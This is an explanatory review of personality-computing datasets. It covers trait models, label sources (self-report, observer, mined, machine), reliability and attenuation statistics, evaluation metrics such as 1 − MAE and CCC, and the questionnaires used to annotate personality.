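# Personality datasets for text, speech and video: questionnaires, label sources and reliability

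## What a personality dataset contains and where its labels come from

Personality computing is a field of computer science in which researchers build programs that infer people's personality from their writing, voice or behaviour on video. The programs learn from personality datasets, which are collections of labelled examples. Each example pairs a recorded behaviour, such as an essay or a phone call, with a label, a score or type that represents the personality of the person who produced it. Two datasets can contain very similar recordings but have labels from quite different sources, and a program learns to predict the kind of label it was trained on.

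The same person can get different extraversion labels from different sources. Suppose a woman posts a three-minute video of herself talking about a holiday. Researchers send her a questionnaire, and her answers give her 2.8 out of 5 for extraversion, near the middle of the scale. Ten strangers watch the video and answer the same questions about her, and their ratings average 4, which is high. Her social media profile lists her personality type as INFP, where the I stands for introversion.

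All three labels can be accurate records of different things. Her own score reflects how she sees herself across her life, the strangers' ratings reflect the impression she made in three minutes of video, and the four letters are the result of an unidentified test that she took and chose to publish. Developers could call a program trained on any of these labels an extraversion detector, but what it predicts depends on the label. A program trained on many people's own scores will predict how people describe themselves, one trained on strangers' ratings will predict what viewers think of a clip, and one trained on published types will predict which letters people put on their profiles.

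### Traits, and three ways of organising them

*Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) defines a personality trait as a relatively stable pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that varies from person to person. Stability distinguishes a trait from a passing state. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of an introvert who acts like an extravert in lively company where they feel at ease, without their personality changing. Researchers can't observe a trait directly, so they estimate it from people's answers or behaviour, and every estimate contains some error.

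The Big Five is the standard model in academic psychology. It grew out of the idea that people will have coined words for every personality difference that matters to them. Researchers collected such words, asked people how well each one described them, and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They repeatedly found five groups. Openness includes curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness includes organisation and responsibility, and extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion. Agreeableness includes compassion and trust, and neuroticism includes anxiety and emotional volatility. Each trait is a continuum and divides into narrower traits, called facets. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi's *A Survey of Personality Computing* (2014) reviewed 81 computing studies, 76 of which used the Big Five. The model only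 describes personality, and Schwaba and colleagues point out that other languages and cultures often yield different structures, that humour falls outside the five traits, and that anger combines low agreeableness with high neuroticism.

HEXACO has six traits, including honesty-humility, which the Big Five lacks. Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton began building its questionnaire in 2000, after studies of personality words in several languages had found a sixth group. Lee and Ashton write in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* that people with very low honesty-humility scores flatter others to get what they want and feel a strong sense of self-importance. *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity*, a study that uses the model, explains that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness stay much the same as in the Big Five, while HEXACO's agreeableness and emotionality divide the content of Big Five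 agreeableness and neuroticism differently. An agreeableness score from one model is therefore a poor substitute for one from the other, even though the column in the data file has the same name. This problem seldom comes up in practice, because few datasets use HEXACO. *On Text-based Personality Computing*, a review by Fang, Giachanou and colleagues (2022), found one use of HEXACO among 60 studies of personality in text, compared with 45 of the Big Five and 14 of the MBTI.

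The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types. Isabel Briggs Myers and her mother, Katharine Cook Briggs, based it on Carl Jung's theories. Each type, such as INFP, combines one letter from each of four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition (trusting concrete or abstract information), thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving (liking structure or change). According to the Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument*, the result places a person in a category and does not measure how strong the person's preference is.

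Most psychologists object to splitting scores into two letters this way. Suppose the answers on extraversion add up to a number from 0 to 100, with the cut at 50. People at 49 and 51 get opposite letters, while people at 51 and 95 get the same one. The cut would do little harm if people fell into two distinct groups and hardly anyone scored near 50, but the evidence is against that. *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989) compared the MBTI answers of 468 adults with self-reports and peer ratings on a Big Five questionnaire, and found no support for true either-or preferences or distinct types. Later studies using statistical methods designed to detect hidden categories have found almost none in personality, at least where researchers checked their results against simulated data.

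The letters still carry some information, because in the same 1989 data each of the four MBTI scales measured aspects of one of the Big Five. An "I" on a profile, for example, is a very coarse measure of extraversion. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* reports that the psychological literature consistently finds no validity in the MBTI, which is hard to reconcile with those correlations. The survey is more convincing when it explains why computer scientists keep using the MBTI. People post their types in large numbers, and ready-made categories suit classification programs.

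### The parts of a dataset

The first thing to know about a personality dataset is how many people it covers and who they are. Collecting personality data is difficult and expensive, so there are many small datasets and very few large ones. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists datasets ranging from 11 people to six million. A dataset also contains samples of these people's behaviour. Researchers may ask for the samples, for example by setting students an essay, or gather what people produced for their own reasons, such as posts and video blogs.

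The instrument is the tool used to measure personality, usually a questionnaire. People mark how far they agree with statements such as "I am outgoing, sociable", and the researchers convert the answers into a score for each trait. Observers can rate someone on the same statements, with "this person" in place of "I". The instrument is often the worst-documented part of a dataset. Of the 60 text studies in their review, Fang and colleagues found five that relied on types or scores people had mentioned online, where nobody can trace the questionnaire, and 14 that used proprietary instruments with no public evidence of quality. The other 41 used an existing instrument, but nine did not name it, and only four reported how reliable or valid it was.

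Processing can lose more information. Fang and colleagues identified 18 datasets that they thought other researchers might be able to obtain, and all of them contained only final scores or types, without the answers to individual questions. Early researchers who studied text also tended to split Big Five scores at the average or the median and train programs on the resulting "high" and "low" labels. This gives continuous data the same kind of arbitrary boundary that psychologists dislike in the MBTI.

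A label's source is the person or program that produced it. There are four kinds. Self-report labels come from a questionnaire that the person being labelled answers for the researchers. Observer ratings come from other people. Mined labels are personality types and scores that people have published about themselves online, which researchers then collect. Machine labels come from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. The model may score existing material, draft labels for people to correct, or write new text to fit a personality chosen in advance.

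The unit of annotation is the person or clip that a label describes. A person-level label covers everything the person wrote or recorded. If 50 people contribute 100 posts each, the file has 5,000 rows but only 50 independent labels. If the same person's posts appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the author. A clip-level label belongs to one recording, and another recording of the same person may get a different one. *First Impressions* (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018), a survey of personality judgements from images and video, cites experiments in which ratings of the same face shifted from one photograph to the next. Labels meant to measure impressions should capture these shifts, which are noise when the aim is to measure the person's own personality.

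### The lens model: recognition and perception

The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the lens model to explain how living beings gather information about their surroundings, and later researchers applied it to how people judge one another. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi use it to distinguish tasks that look identical.

The woman in the video has some level of extraversion, which a camera cannot record directly. In the model's first step, externalisation, the trait affects things that others could notice, such as the energy of her voice, her gestures and her choice of words. These are called distal cues. In the next step, perception, an observer experiences them as proximal cues. For instance, a microphone registers acoustic energy, which a listener hears as loudness. In the final step, attribution, the listener combines the loudness with the other cues and judges, for example, that she is outgoing.

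In the lens model, ecological validity is how closely a distal cue is associated with the trait, and representation validity is how closely a proximal cue is associated with the judgement. A cue can be strong on one measure and weak on the other. If the woman spoke loudly only because she was filming beside a busy road, her loudness doesn't indicate how extraverted she is, but listeners who associate loud voices with extraverts will still rate her as highly extraverted.

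Jacques Junior and colleagues write behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, *B* = *f*(*P*, *S*), and apparent personality, the impression that strangers form, as a function of the observer as well, *A* = *f*(*P*, *S*, *O*). They illustrate this with composite faces that other researchers made from a large video dataset by averaging the 100 faces rated highest on each trait and, separately, the 100 rated lowest. The composites for high extraversion and high openness looked female, and those for low extraversion and low openness looked male. Jacques Junior and colleagues attribute this to rater bias, which is plausible, but the composites alone cannot rule out that the men and women in the clips behaved differently.

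Vinciarelli and Mohammadi define two prediction tasks from the two sides of the lens. Personality recognition means predicting people's self-reports from their distal cues. Personality perception means predicting the traits that observers attribute to them, ideally from proximal cues. In 2014 programs had no access to proximal cues and used distal ones as an approximation, and the methods that worked for one task also worked for the other. A recognition program and a perception program can therefore share their recordings, their measurements and their learning algorithm, and differ only in the column of labels. (A third task, personality synthesis, runs in the opposite direction: designers generate a voice or a face that will lead people to attribute a chosen personality to an artificial character.)

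Both surveys follow the tradition of treating self-reports as the "true" or "real" personality. There is some evidence for this convention. People who want a job may well deny that they tend to be lazy, but Vinciarelli and Mohammadi note that self-reports generally correlate well with ratings by spouses and relatives, who have less reason to flatter. Even so, a self-report is only one of several measurements and has its own errors.

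Datasets usually store the average of the observers' ratings, which may be a score that no observer gave. If five of the ten strangers gave the woman a 5 and the other five gave her a 3, her label is 4. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi accept the average as a summary of what the raters have in common, but say it isn't anyone's actual impression. Jacques Junior and colleagues are more critical, because averaging hides differences between groups of observers, for instance between cultures. They add that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because the task is ambiguous.

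The other two label sources fit the lens less well. A mined label resembles a self-report, but the person chose to publish it, so the label is itself a piece of behaviour. A language model that scores a transcript takes the observer's place. A program trained on those scores will reproduce the language model's scoring, which may or may not match the judgements of human readers.

### Reliability, validity and cost

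Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under comparable conditions would give the same score. Random errors, such as misreading a question, lower it. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is supposed to measure. It is lowered by systematic errors, such as a neuroticism question that actually measures something else.

People answer the MBTI fairly consistently, but this does not show that personality types exist, because they could answer just as consistently if extraversion were a smooth continuum. The Myers & Briggs Foundation reports that 1,721 adults took the test twice, 6 to 15 weeks apart, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between the two rounds, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, pooled results from 193 studies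 and found that answers to the questions within each scale correlated well with one another. None of those studies tested whether the answers had the structure that the MBTI's theory predicts.

Validity also depends on what someone claims a score measures. The strangers' average of 4 may be an excellent measure of the impression the video makes but a poor measure of how the woman sees herself. Errors of either sort carry over into any program trained on the labels. Fang and colleagues cite work by Akrami and co-authors in which programs did better with small, accurately labelled datasets than with large, error-prone ones. But none of the 60 studies in their review dealt with measurement error.

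This neglect is partly due to the work of collecting questionnaire answers. Self-reports require every participant to answer between about ten and 240 questions. Observer ratings multiply the work. If ten raters each answer ten questions about each of 300 clips, the researchers need 30,000 answers. Mined and machine labels avoid most of that work, but researchers give up control over the instrument.

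| Label source | What it measures | Cost | Typical scale | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person (self-report label) | How people describe themselves | High: researchers must recruit each participant | Dozens to a few thousand people; one Facebook project reached six million | Wish to look good; careless answers |
| Observers (observer rating) | The impression a person or clip makes | High: several raters for every person or clip | Hundreds to thousands of people or clips | Raters' stereotypes and disagreements |
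| Search of online posts (mined label) | The type or score people publish about themselves | Low | About 1,500 to 10,000 authors | Unknown tests; unusual people who publish results |
| Language model (machine label) | The model's judgement, or the personality it had instructions to portray | Very low per label | As many texts as the computing budget allows | The model's own biases, repeated across the whole dataset |

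## How label reliability is measured and what it limits

Psychologists treat an observed score as the sum of two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*X* is the observed score, such as the 2.8 for extraversion that the woman with the holiday video got from her questionnaire. *T* is the true score, the average she would get if she could answer the same questionnaire endlessly under comparable conditions, with no memory of earlier rounds. *E* is the random error that pushed her observed score above or below that average. The true score can still be inaccurate, because averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs every time. If the questions always lead her to overstate her sociability by half a point, her true score is half a point too high.

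If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

A reliability of 0.80 means that true scores account for 80% of the variance between people and error accounts for the other 20%. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the error variance is 0.2 in both groups, reliability is 0.80 in a mixed population with a true variance of 0.8, but only 0.50 among sales staff who are all fairly outgoing and have a true variance of 0.2.

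The typical error in a score, in points on the scale, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), a study of mock job interviews, reports a standard deviation of 0.82 and a reliability of 0.89 for students' self-reported extraversion on a five-point scale. That makes the typical error about 0.27 points, so a label of 2.8 is hard to tell apart from one of 3.0.

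Nobody can observe *T*, so researchers measure the same people several times, varying the questions, the day or the rater, and check how well the results agree. This detects only errors that change from one measurement to the next.

### Questions, occasions and raters

Cronbach's alpha compares the questions within one scale. For *k* questions,

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

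If the questions have nothing in common, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. The more the answers rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the total becomes, and the closer alpha gets to 1. When all questions have equal variance, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.40 between them give an alpha of 0.87. Twenty such questions would give 0.93, so alpha can be high simply because the questionnaire is long.

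Alpha's weakness is that people answer all the questions in one sitting. Someone in a bad mood may give gloomier answers to every neuroticism question. Those answers still correlate, so the effect of the mood counts as true score. So does the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything or a wish to look good.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same questionnaire, so changes in mood between rounds lower it. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, cite estimates between 0.67 and 0.85 for Big Five traits, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. A second round doesn't reveal errors that recur, such as a question that someone misunderstands in the same way both times, and people who remember their earlier answers can make a scale look more reliable than it is. Over long intervals, real change in a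 trait also counts as error. The correlations can be very low for behaviour that varies more than questionnaire answers do. Hickman and colleagues cite correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 between ratings from job interviews a year apart. They also cite evidence that test-retest reliability predicts the validity of personality scales better than alpha does, so dataset papers that report only alpha leave out the more informative figure.

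For ratings by several people, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). They divide the variance of the ratings into differences between the people rated (*P*), differences between generous and strict raters (*R*), and a remainder (*E*) that includes one rater's particular reaction to one particular person. Two versions of the ICC for a single rater are:

consistency = *P* / (*P* + *E*)

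absolute agreement = *P* / (*P* + *R* + *E*)

If one rater gives three people scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a second gives them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is 1 because both raters put the people in the same order with the same gaps. Absolute agreement is 0.67 because the second rater scores everyone a point higher. Consistency is enough if the same raters judge everyone, since their generosity shifts all the labels equally. If different clips go to different raters, a clip can get a high label just because its rater was generous, so researchers need a measure that counts differences in generosity as error.

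An ICC can also describe either one rater or the average of *k* raters, and the difference is often large. In one of the mock-interview samples, the mean ICC across the five traits was 0.72 for the average of three raters and 0.46 for one rater. In another, it was 0.60 for the average of four raters and 0.27 for one. Most datasets store averages, so the higher figure is the reliability of the label, while the lower one is the reliability of a single rater. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't specify the version.

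The raters usually all watch the same recording. If the person recorded was in unusually high spirits that day, all the raters see it, and that mood becomes part of the true score. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also can't detect a prejudice that all the raters share.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on categories, such as "introvert" and "extravert". For each clip, researchers work out the share of rater pairs that agree. If four out of five raters choose "extravert", 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree. They average this share over all clips and compare it with the agreement expected by chance, which they calculate from how often raters use each category overall:

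kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose five raters are unanimous on half the clips and split four to one on the other half. On average, 80% of pairs of raters agree. If the two categories are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. But if every majority chose "extravert", that category makes up 90% of the ratings, so chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) and kappa falls to −0.11. Raters who agree this often may just be using the same word for nearly everyone. Like the ICC, kappa does not detect shared prejudice or the mood of the day. With ordered categories, it also treats a difference of one category as a complete disagreement.

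All these coefficients require repeated measurements, which some datasets lack. First Impressions is a set of 10,000 short YouTube clips that the competition organiser ChaLearn uses in its contests. Annotators compared the clips in pairs, and only one annotator judged each pair. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) reports that the organisers therefore had to run a separate experiment to measure agreement between annotators.

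### How many raters a label needs

Averaging the scores of *k* raters leaves the true variance as it is and divides the error variance by *k*, because independent errors partly cancel out. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρₖ that of the average:

ρₖ = *k*ρ₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ₁)

This is the same calculation as the short formula for alpha, with raters in place of questions. It also works in reverse:

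ρ₁ = ρₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1)ρₖ)

In the mock interviews, the average of four raters' scores had an ICC of 0.51 for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. One rater's reliability was therefore about 0.51 / (4 − 3 × 0.51) = 0.21. Averaging eight raters' scores would raise the reliability to about 0.68. Reaching 0.80 would take about 16 raters, and reaching 0.90 would take about 35.

Extraversion needs far fewer raters. Its four-rater average had an ICC of 0.78 in the same sample, which implies 0.47 for one rater, and five raters would be enough to reach 0.80. A dataset with the same number of raters for every trait will therefore have much more reliable labels for some traits than for others. If a model predicts extraversion better than neuroticism, part of the difference may be due to the more reliable extraversion labels.

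### Attenuation and the ceiling on a model's score

Unreliable scores make correlations look smaller. Take two measures, *X* = *T*ₓ + *E*ₓ and *Y* = *T*ᵧ + *E*ᵧ, whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, the extent to which *X* and *Y* vary together, so Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*ₓ, *T*ᵧ). They do add to the spread of each measure. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores. It follows that

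observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this shrinkage. In the mock-interview sample, self-reports and observer ratings of emotional stability correlated at 0.20. The self-reports had an alpha of 0.87 and the four-rater averages an ICC of 0.51, so the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.87 × 0.51), or about 0.30. This is an estimate of the correlation between the students' true self-report scores and the average rating from an unlimited number of similar raters watching the same videos. The two would still differ a great deal, so random error explains only part of the disagreement.

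The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 289 students, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.31, and the corrected interval runs from 0.13 to 0.46. The corrected interval assumes that both reliabilities are exactly right, which they probably aren't, because alpha doesn't count the students' mood on the day as error. If the reliability of the self-reports were 0.75, the corrected correlation would be 0.32.

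The same formula limits how well a machine learning model can predict the labels. If a model's predictions matched the true scores perfectly, their correlation with the observed labels would be 1 × √(reliability of the labels). For labels with a reliability of 0.51, this is about 0.71, and no model can be expected to do better on new people unless it can predict the raters' random errors.

Under the same assumptions, one extra human rater would correlate with the four-rater average at √(0.21 × 0.51), or about 0.33, which is far below 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.40 would therefore predict that average better than a typical single rater. Hickman and colleagues use the single-rater ICC as their standard for an adequate model. This is rather lenient, because the single-rater ICC measures agreement between two individual raters, while their models are compared with an average, which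 contains less error.

Self-report labels with test-retest reliabilities of 0.67 to 0.85 allow maximum correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. Novikov and colleagues reviewed models from studies published since 2017 and put the credible upper limit for them much lower, at 0.42 to 0.48 depending on the trait. Correcting 0.48 for a label reliability of 0.67 raises it only to 0.59. Questionnaire noise did hold these models back, but most of the shortfall must have had other causes, such as a lack of relevant information in the recordings and posts.

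### When raters share a bias

The formulas for averaging and attenuation assume that errors are independent. Averaging more raters reduces their individual errors but not a bias they share. Suppose each rating consists of the person's trait, a bias common to all raters, and the individual rater's error, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. The shared bias counts as true score because it is the same for every rater, so one rater's reliability is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50. The average of 16 raters has a reliability of 0.94, but its correlation with the trait is only 0.69, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise that correlation to no more than 0.71.

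A model can learn such a bias if its cause is visible. In the First Impressions labels, being female correlates at 0.21 with apparent extraversion and at 0.17 with apparent openness, though real differences in behaviour may contribute, as with the composite faces. Annotators also labelled whether they would invite the person to a job interview, and the differences in those labels are harder to justify. Among people of working age, men's chances of an invitation rose with age, while women's were highest at 19 to 24 and then fell. The contest's winning model reproduced the pattern for men, but for women it moved the peak to 25 to 32. Copying the annotators' bias raises a model's score because the test labels contain the same bias.

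Shared errors also distort the correction for attenuation. If a woman and her husband both want her to look good, their errors are correlated, which inflates the correlation between their ratings, and the correction inflates it further. If a model exceeds its supposed ceiling, this suggests that either the reliability estimate is too low or the model is predicting the errors in the labels. Fang and colleagues recommend factor analysis to separate trait variance from systematic influences such as questionnaire design or the time of data collection, but it can only identify influences that varied in the study. If all the raters hold the same stereotype, researchers can't detect it from the ratings and need outside evidence about the person.

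### The cost of turning scores into classes

Splitting labels at the median, as many text researchers did, adds to the noise. For a normally distributed trait, the correlation between the original score and the two-class version is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Any correlation with a normally distributed prediction shrinks by the same factor, for example from 0.30 to 0.24. In a study of weak correlations, splitting the labels loses about as much statistical precision as discarding 36% of the participants.

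Researchers usually split the predictions as well and report accuracy, the percentage of people for whom the two classes match. If scores and predictions are jointly normal and both are cut at the median,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A scatter plot of each person's predicted score against their label shows why. When the cloud of points is stretched until it is round, the lines marking the median prediction and the median label cross at an angle that depends only on *r*. The misclassified people fill two opposite wedges between these lines. The wedges cover half the cloud when *r* = 0 and narrow to nothing as *r* approaches 1.

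A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, and one of 0.50 to 67%. Novikov and colleagues got the same conversions by simulating ten million people for each value of *r*. A model with a respectable-sounding correlation of 0.30 therefore sounds like a failure when its result is reported as 60% accuracy.

Label reliability also limits classification accuracy. If labels are made by a median split of scores with a reliability of 0.51, even a model that predicted everyone's true score exactly would match the labels only about 75% of the time. With a reliability of 0.85, it would match them 87% of the time. Novikov and colleagues noted that one study reported perfect accuracy for some Big Five traits, although even people who retake the same test don't always get the same result. Perfect accuracy is more likely to come from a faulty evaluation than from an exceptional model.

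Accuracy also rises when researchers discard people who score near the middle, as some do. A model with a correlation of 0.50 is 67% accurate on everyone, but the same model is about 76% accurate if the test includes only the top and bottom quarters. The baseline can also vary. Questionnaire scores come in steps, so many people are tied at the median and the two classes are seldom equal in size. If 60% of people are in the "high" class, a program that always answers "high" is 60% accurate.

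### Why a constant guess can score 88%

Studies that keep the continuous scores often measure prediction error. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between predictions and labels, and mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of those differences. In the ChaLearn contests, labels run from 0 to 1 and predictions are scored by 1 − MAE, which is confusingly called accuracy. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 218 modelling studies and found that 14 used this measure, 11 of them as their only measure.

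Labels tend to cluster near the middle of the scale, so a program that always predicts the mean is usually close. *Explaining First Impressions*, the organisers' paper on the 2017 ChaLearn job interview contest, reports that such a program scored an average of 0.881 across the five traits, while the winning model averaged 0.917.

| Trait | Constant mean | Fourth-ranked team | Winning team | Share of the constant's error that the winner removed |
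|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.8833 | 0.8747 | 0.9170 | 29% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.8745 | 0.8659 | 0.9197 | 36% |
| Extraversion | 0.8780 | 0.8788 | 0.9212 | 35% |
| Agreeableness | 0.8935 | 0.8910 | 0.9137 | 19% |
| Emotional stability | 0.8773 | 0.8632 | 0.9146 | 30% |

The fourth-ranked team did worse than the constant on every trait except extraversion. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that the winner's model removed almost twice as much of the error for conscientiousness as for agreeableness, although its scores for the two traits are less than one percentage point apart. Agreeableness labels vary less, so they are easy to guess and leave little room for improvement.

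Scores (1 − MAE) fall in such a narrow range that mediocre and good models look alike. If labels are normally distributed and predictions are well calibrated, a model's MAE equals the MAE of a constant prediction times √(1 − *r*²). On First Impressions, a correlation of 0.30 would score about 0.887, one of 0.50 about 0.897 and one of 0.70 about 0.915. The winner's 0.917 suggests a correlation of roughly 0.7, which is good. The organisers also split the labels at the mean and found that classifiers based on the winning system and simpler variants of it were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. By the arcsine rule, this corresponds to correlations of about 0.56 to 0.75.

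*On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) is more optimistic about the same baseline, arguing that because a constant prediction already scores about 0.88, even a small improvement means that a model generalises much better. This is fair for the step from 0.88 to 0.92, but it does not justify reading much into the third decimal place, where many of the differences between leading models lie. Some of the gain may also come from having seen the same speakers in training, since 84% of the test clips come from videos that also supplied training clips.

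The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) exposes constant guessing. With *r* as the ordinary correlation, *s* as the standard deviations and *m* as the means of predictions (*p*) and labels (*g*),

CCC = 2*rs*ₚ*s*₉ / (*s*ₚ² + *s*₉² + (*m*ₚ − *m*₉)²)

A program whose predictions barely vary gets a CCC near 0. Liao, Song and Gunes (2022), in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, retrained a range of models on First Impressions and reported both measures. Three versions of one model, using sound, images or both, had a CCC of practically zero and still scored about 0.881, the same as the constant. The model with the highest CCC, 0.63, scored 0.912. (The benchmark also lists a score of 0.990, which is probably a misprint, since that model's score for extraversion was 0.913.)

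MSE has the same weakness, and its size also depends on the units. *Dyadformer* (2021) explains that the organisers of a ChaLearn contest on UDIVA, a set of filmed conversations with self-report labels, converted the questionnaire scores to standard units with a variance of about 1. Always predicting the training mean should therefore give an MSE near 1. Palmero and colleagues, who describe the contest, report an MSE of 0.889 for this constant prediction, 0.818 for the organisers' model and 0.769 for the winner, whose error was 13% lower than the constant's. One team did worse than the constant, at 1.058. Another used only age, gender and the number of recording sessions and got 0.825, almost level with the organisers' audiovisual model. The test set contained only 15 people, so even the winner's advantage is uncertain.

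Ordinary correlation alone is also insufficient, because a model that rates everyone a full point too high can still have a correlation of 1. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of psychological computing, recommends pairing it with an error measure. Two recent papers on multimodal models, *EMMR* (2026) and *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (2026), report MAE, MSE and correlation. *BIG5-TPoT* (2025), which predicts traits from text, includes a baseline that always predicts the mean. Other papers still emphasize accuracy or error scores. *Social-MAE* (2025) describes its average of 90.32% on First Impressions as impressive for a model with so little training, although its error is only about 18% lower than that of always predicting the mean. *Perception or Prejudice?* (2026), a benchmark of first impressions,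 uses MAE and the share of exact matches as its main measures and reports rank correlation only in an appendix.

Average errors can also hide where a model fails. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read people's Facebook posts and answer a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as those people would. They compared the results with answers drawn from general population tendencies and with the models' answers without the posts, and they calculated errors separately for people with low, middle and high scores. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. At the extremes, their predictions often stayed close to central values or were accurate at one end and poor at the other.

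## The questionnaires used for annotation

Most personality questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them lowers the trait score. "I am quiet around strangers" is reverse-keyed for extraversion, whereas agreeing with "I am the life of the party" raises the score. Researchers subtract reverse-keyed answers from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1, and then average all the answers for the trait.

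Suppose the woman with the holiday video rated herself on ten extraversion statements, five of them reverse-keyed. She answered 2, 3, 3, 2 and 4 to the ordinary statements, which add up to 14. She answered 3, 4, 3, 2 and 4 to the reverse-keyed ones, which become 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 when reversed and also add up to 14. Her extraversion score is the average, 28/10, or 2.8.

Reverse-keying limits the bias from people who agree with everything. If five of ten statements are reverse-keyed, someone who answers 4 throughout on a five-point scale gets 3.0, the midpoint, because the 4s on those five statements become 2s. This works only if half the statements are reverse-keyed, which is often not the case. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public collection of statements that researchers have used to build many questionnaires. According to IPIP figures, its 50-item Big Five version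 has an even split for extraversion, but eight of the ten emotional stability statements are reverse-keyed. A person who answers 4 throughout therefore gets only 2.4 for emotional stability, and so appears anxious, but gets 3.4 for intellect, the pool's name for openness.

If researchers forget to reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items, an extreme extravert (5 on every regular item and 1 on every reverse-keyed item) and an extreme introvert (the opposite) both score 3.0 on a scale with equal numbers of each. Cronbach's alpha also drops sharply, so a very low alpha is a reason to check the scoring.

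Questionnaires can also score a whole trait in opposite directions under the same name. *Multimodal Fine-Grained Apparent Personality Trait Recognition* (Masumura, Orihashi and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of Japanese self-introduction videos and includes part of the scoring key. Under "neuroticism", the key reverses "gets stressed out easily" and "often feels blue", so a high score means a calm person. In the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item questionnaire from the same pool, a high neuroticism score means the opposite because, according to IPIP notes, the emotional stability scale was reversed and renamed neuroticism. Merging two such datasets by column name would give a model contradictory labels.

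### The instruments

The questionnaires in personality datasets range from 10 items to 240. The NEO-PI-R, named after neuroticism, extraversion and openness, is the longest in common use. *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* (Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann, 2003) gives completion times of about 45 minutes for the NEO-PI-R, 15 for the shorter NEO-FFI and 5 for the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). The paper also introduces the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which takes about a minute.

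| Questionnaire | Items | Items per trait | What it measures | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPI | 10 | 2 | Big Five | Free for any purpose |
| BFI-10 | 10 | 2 | Big Five | Free for research |
| Mini-IPIP | 20 | 4 | Big Five | Public domain |
| BFI-44 | 44 | 8 to 10 | Big Five | Free for research |
| IPIP, 50 items | 50 | 10 | Big Five | Public domain |
| IPIP, 100 items | 100 | 20 | Big Five | Public domain |
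| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 24 | Big Five and 30 facets | Public domain |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | Big Five and 15 facets | Free for research |
| NEO-FFI | 60 | 12 | Big Five | Commercial |
| NEO-PI-R | 240 | 48 | Big Five and 30 facets | Commercial |
| HEXACO-60 | 60 | 10 | Six traits | Free for academic research |
| HEXACO-100 | 100 | 16, plus 4 on altruism | Six traits and their facets | Free for academic research |
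| Official MBTI | About 90, depending on the edition | Varies | Four either-or preferences | Commercial |
| Free MBTI-style tests | Varies | Varies | Four letters, sometimes more | Set by each website |

A questionnaire's licence affects what researchers can publish. According to Testable's *TIPI* page, nobody needs permission to use that questionnaire, and Borchert (2023) explains in *Mini International Personality Item Pool* that the same is true of every IPIP scale. A dataset built on these questionnaires can include the wording of each question. With a commercial questionnaire, researchers may be able to release only the scores.

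Longer questionnaires don't always measure traits in more detail. Johnson (2014) points out that the 100-item IPIP questionnaire, like the 20- and 50-item ones, cannot measure the six facets within each trait, and developed the 120-item version to measure them.

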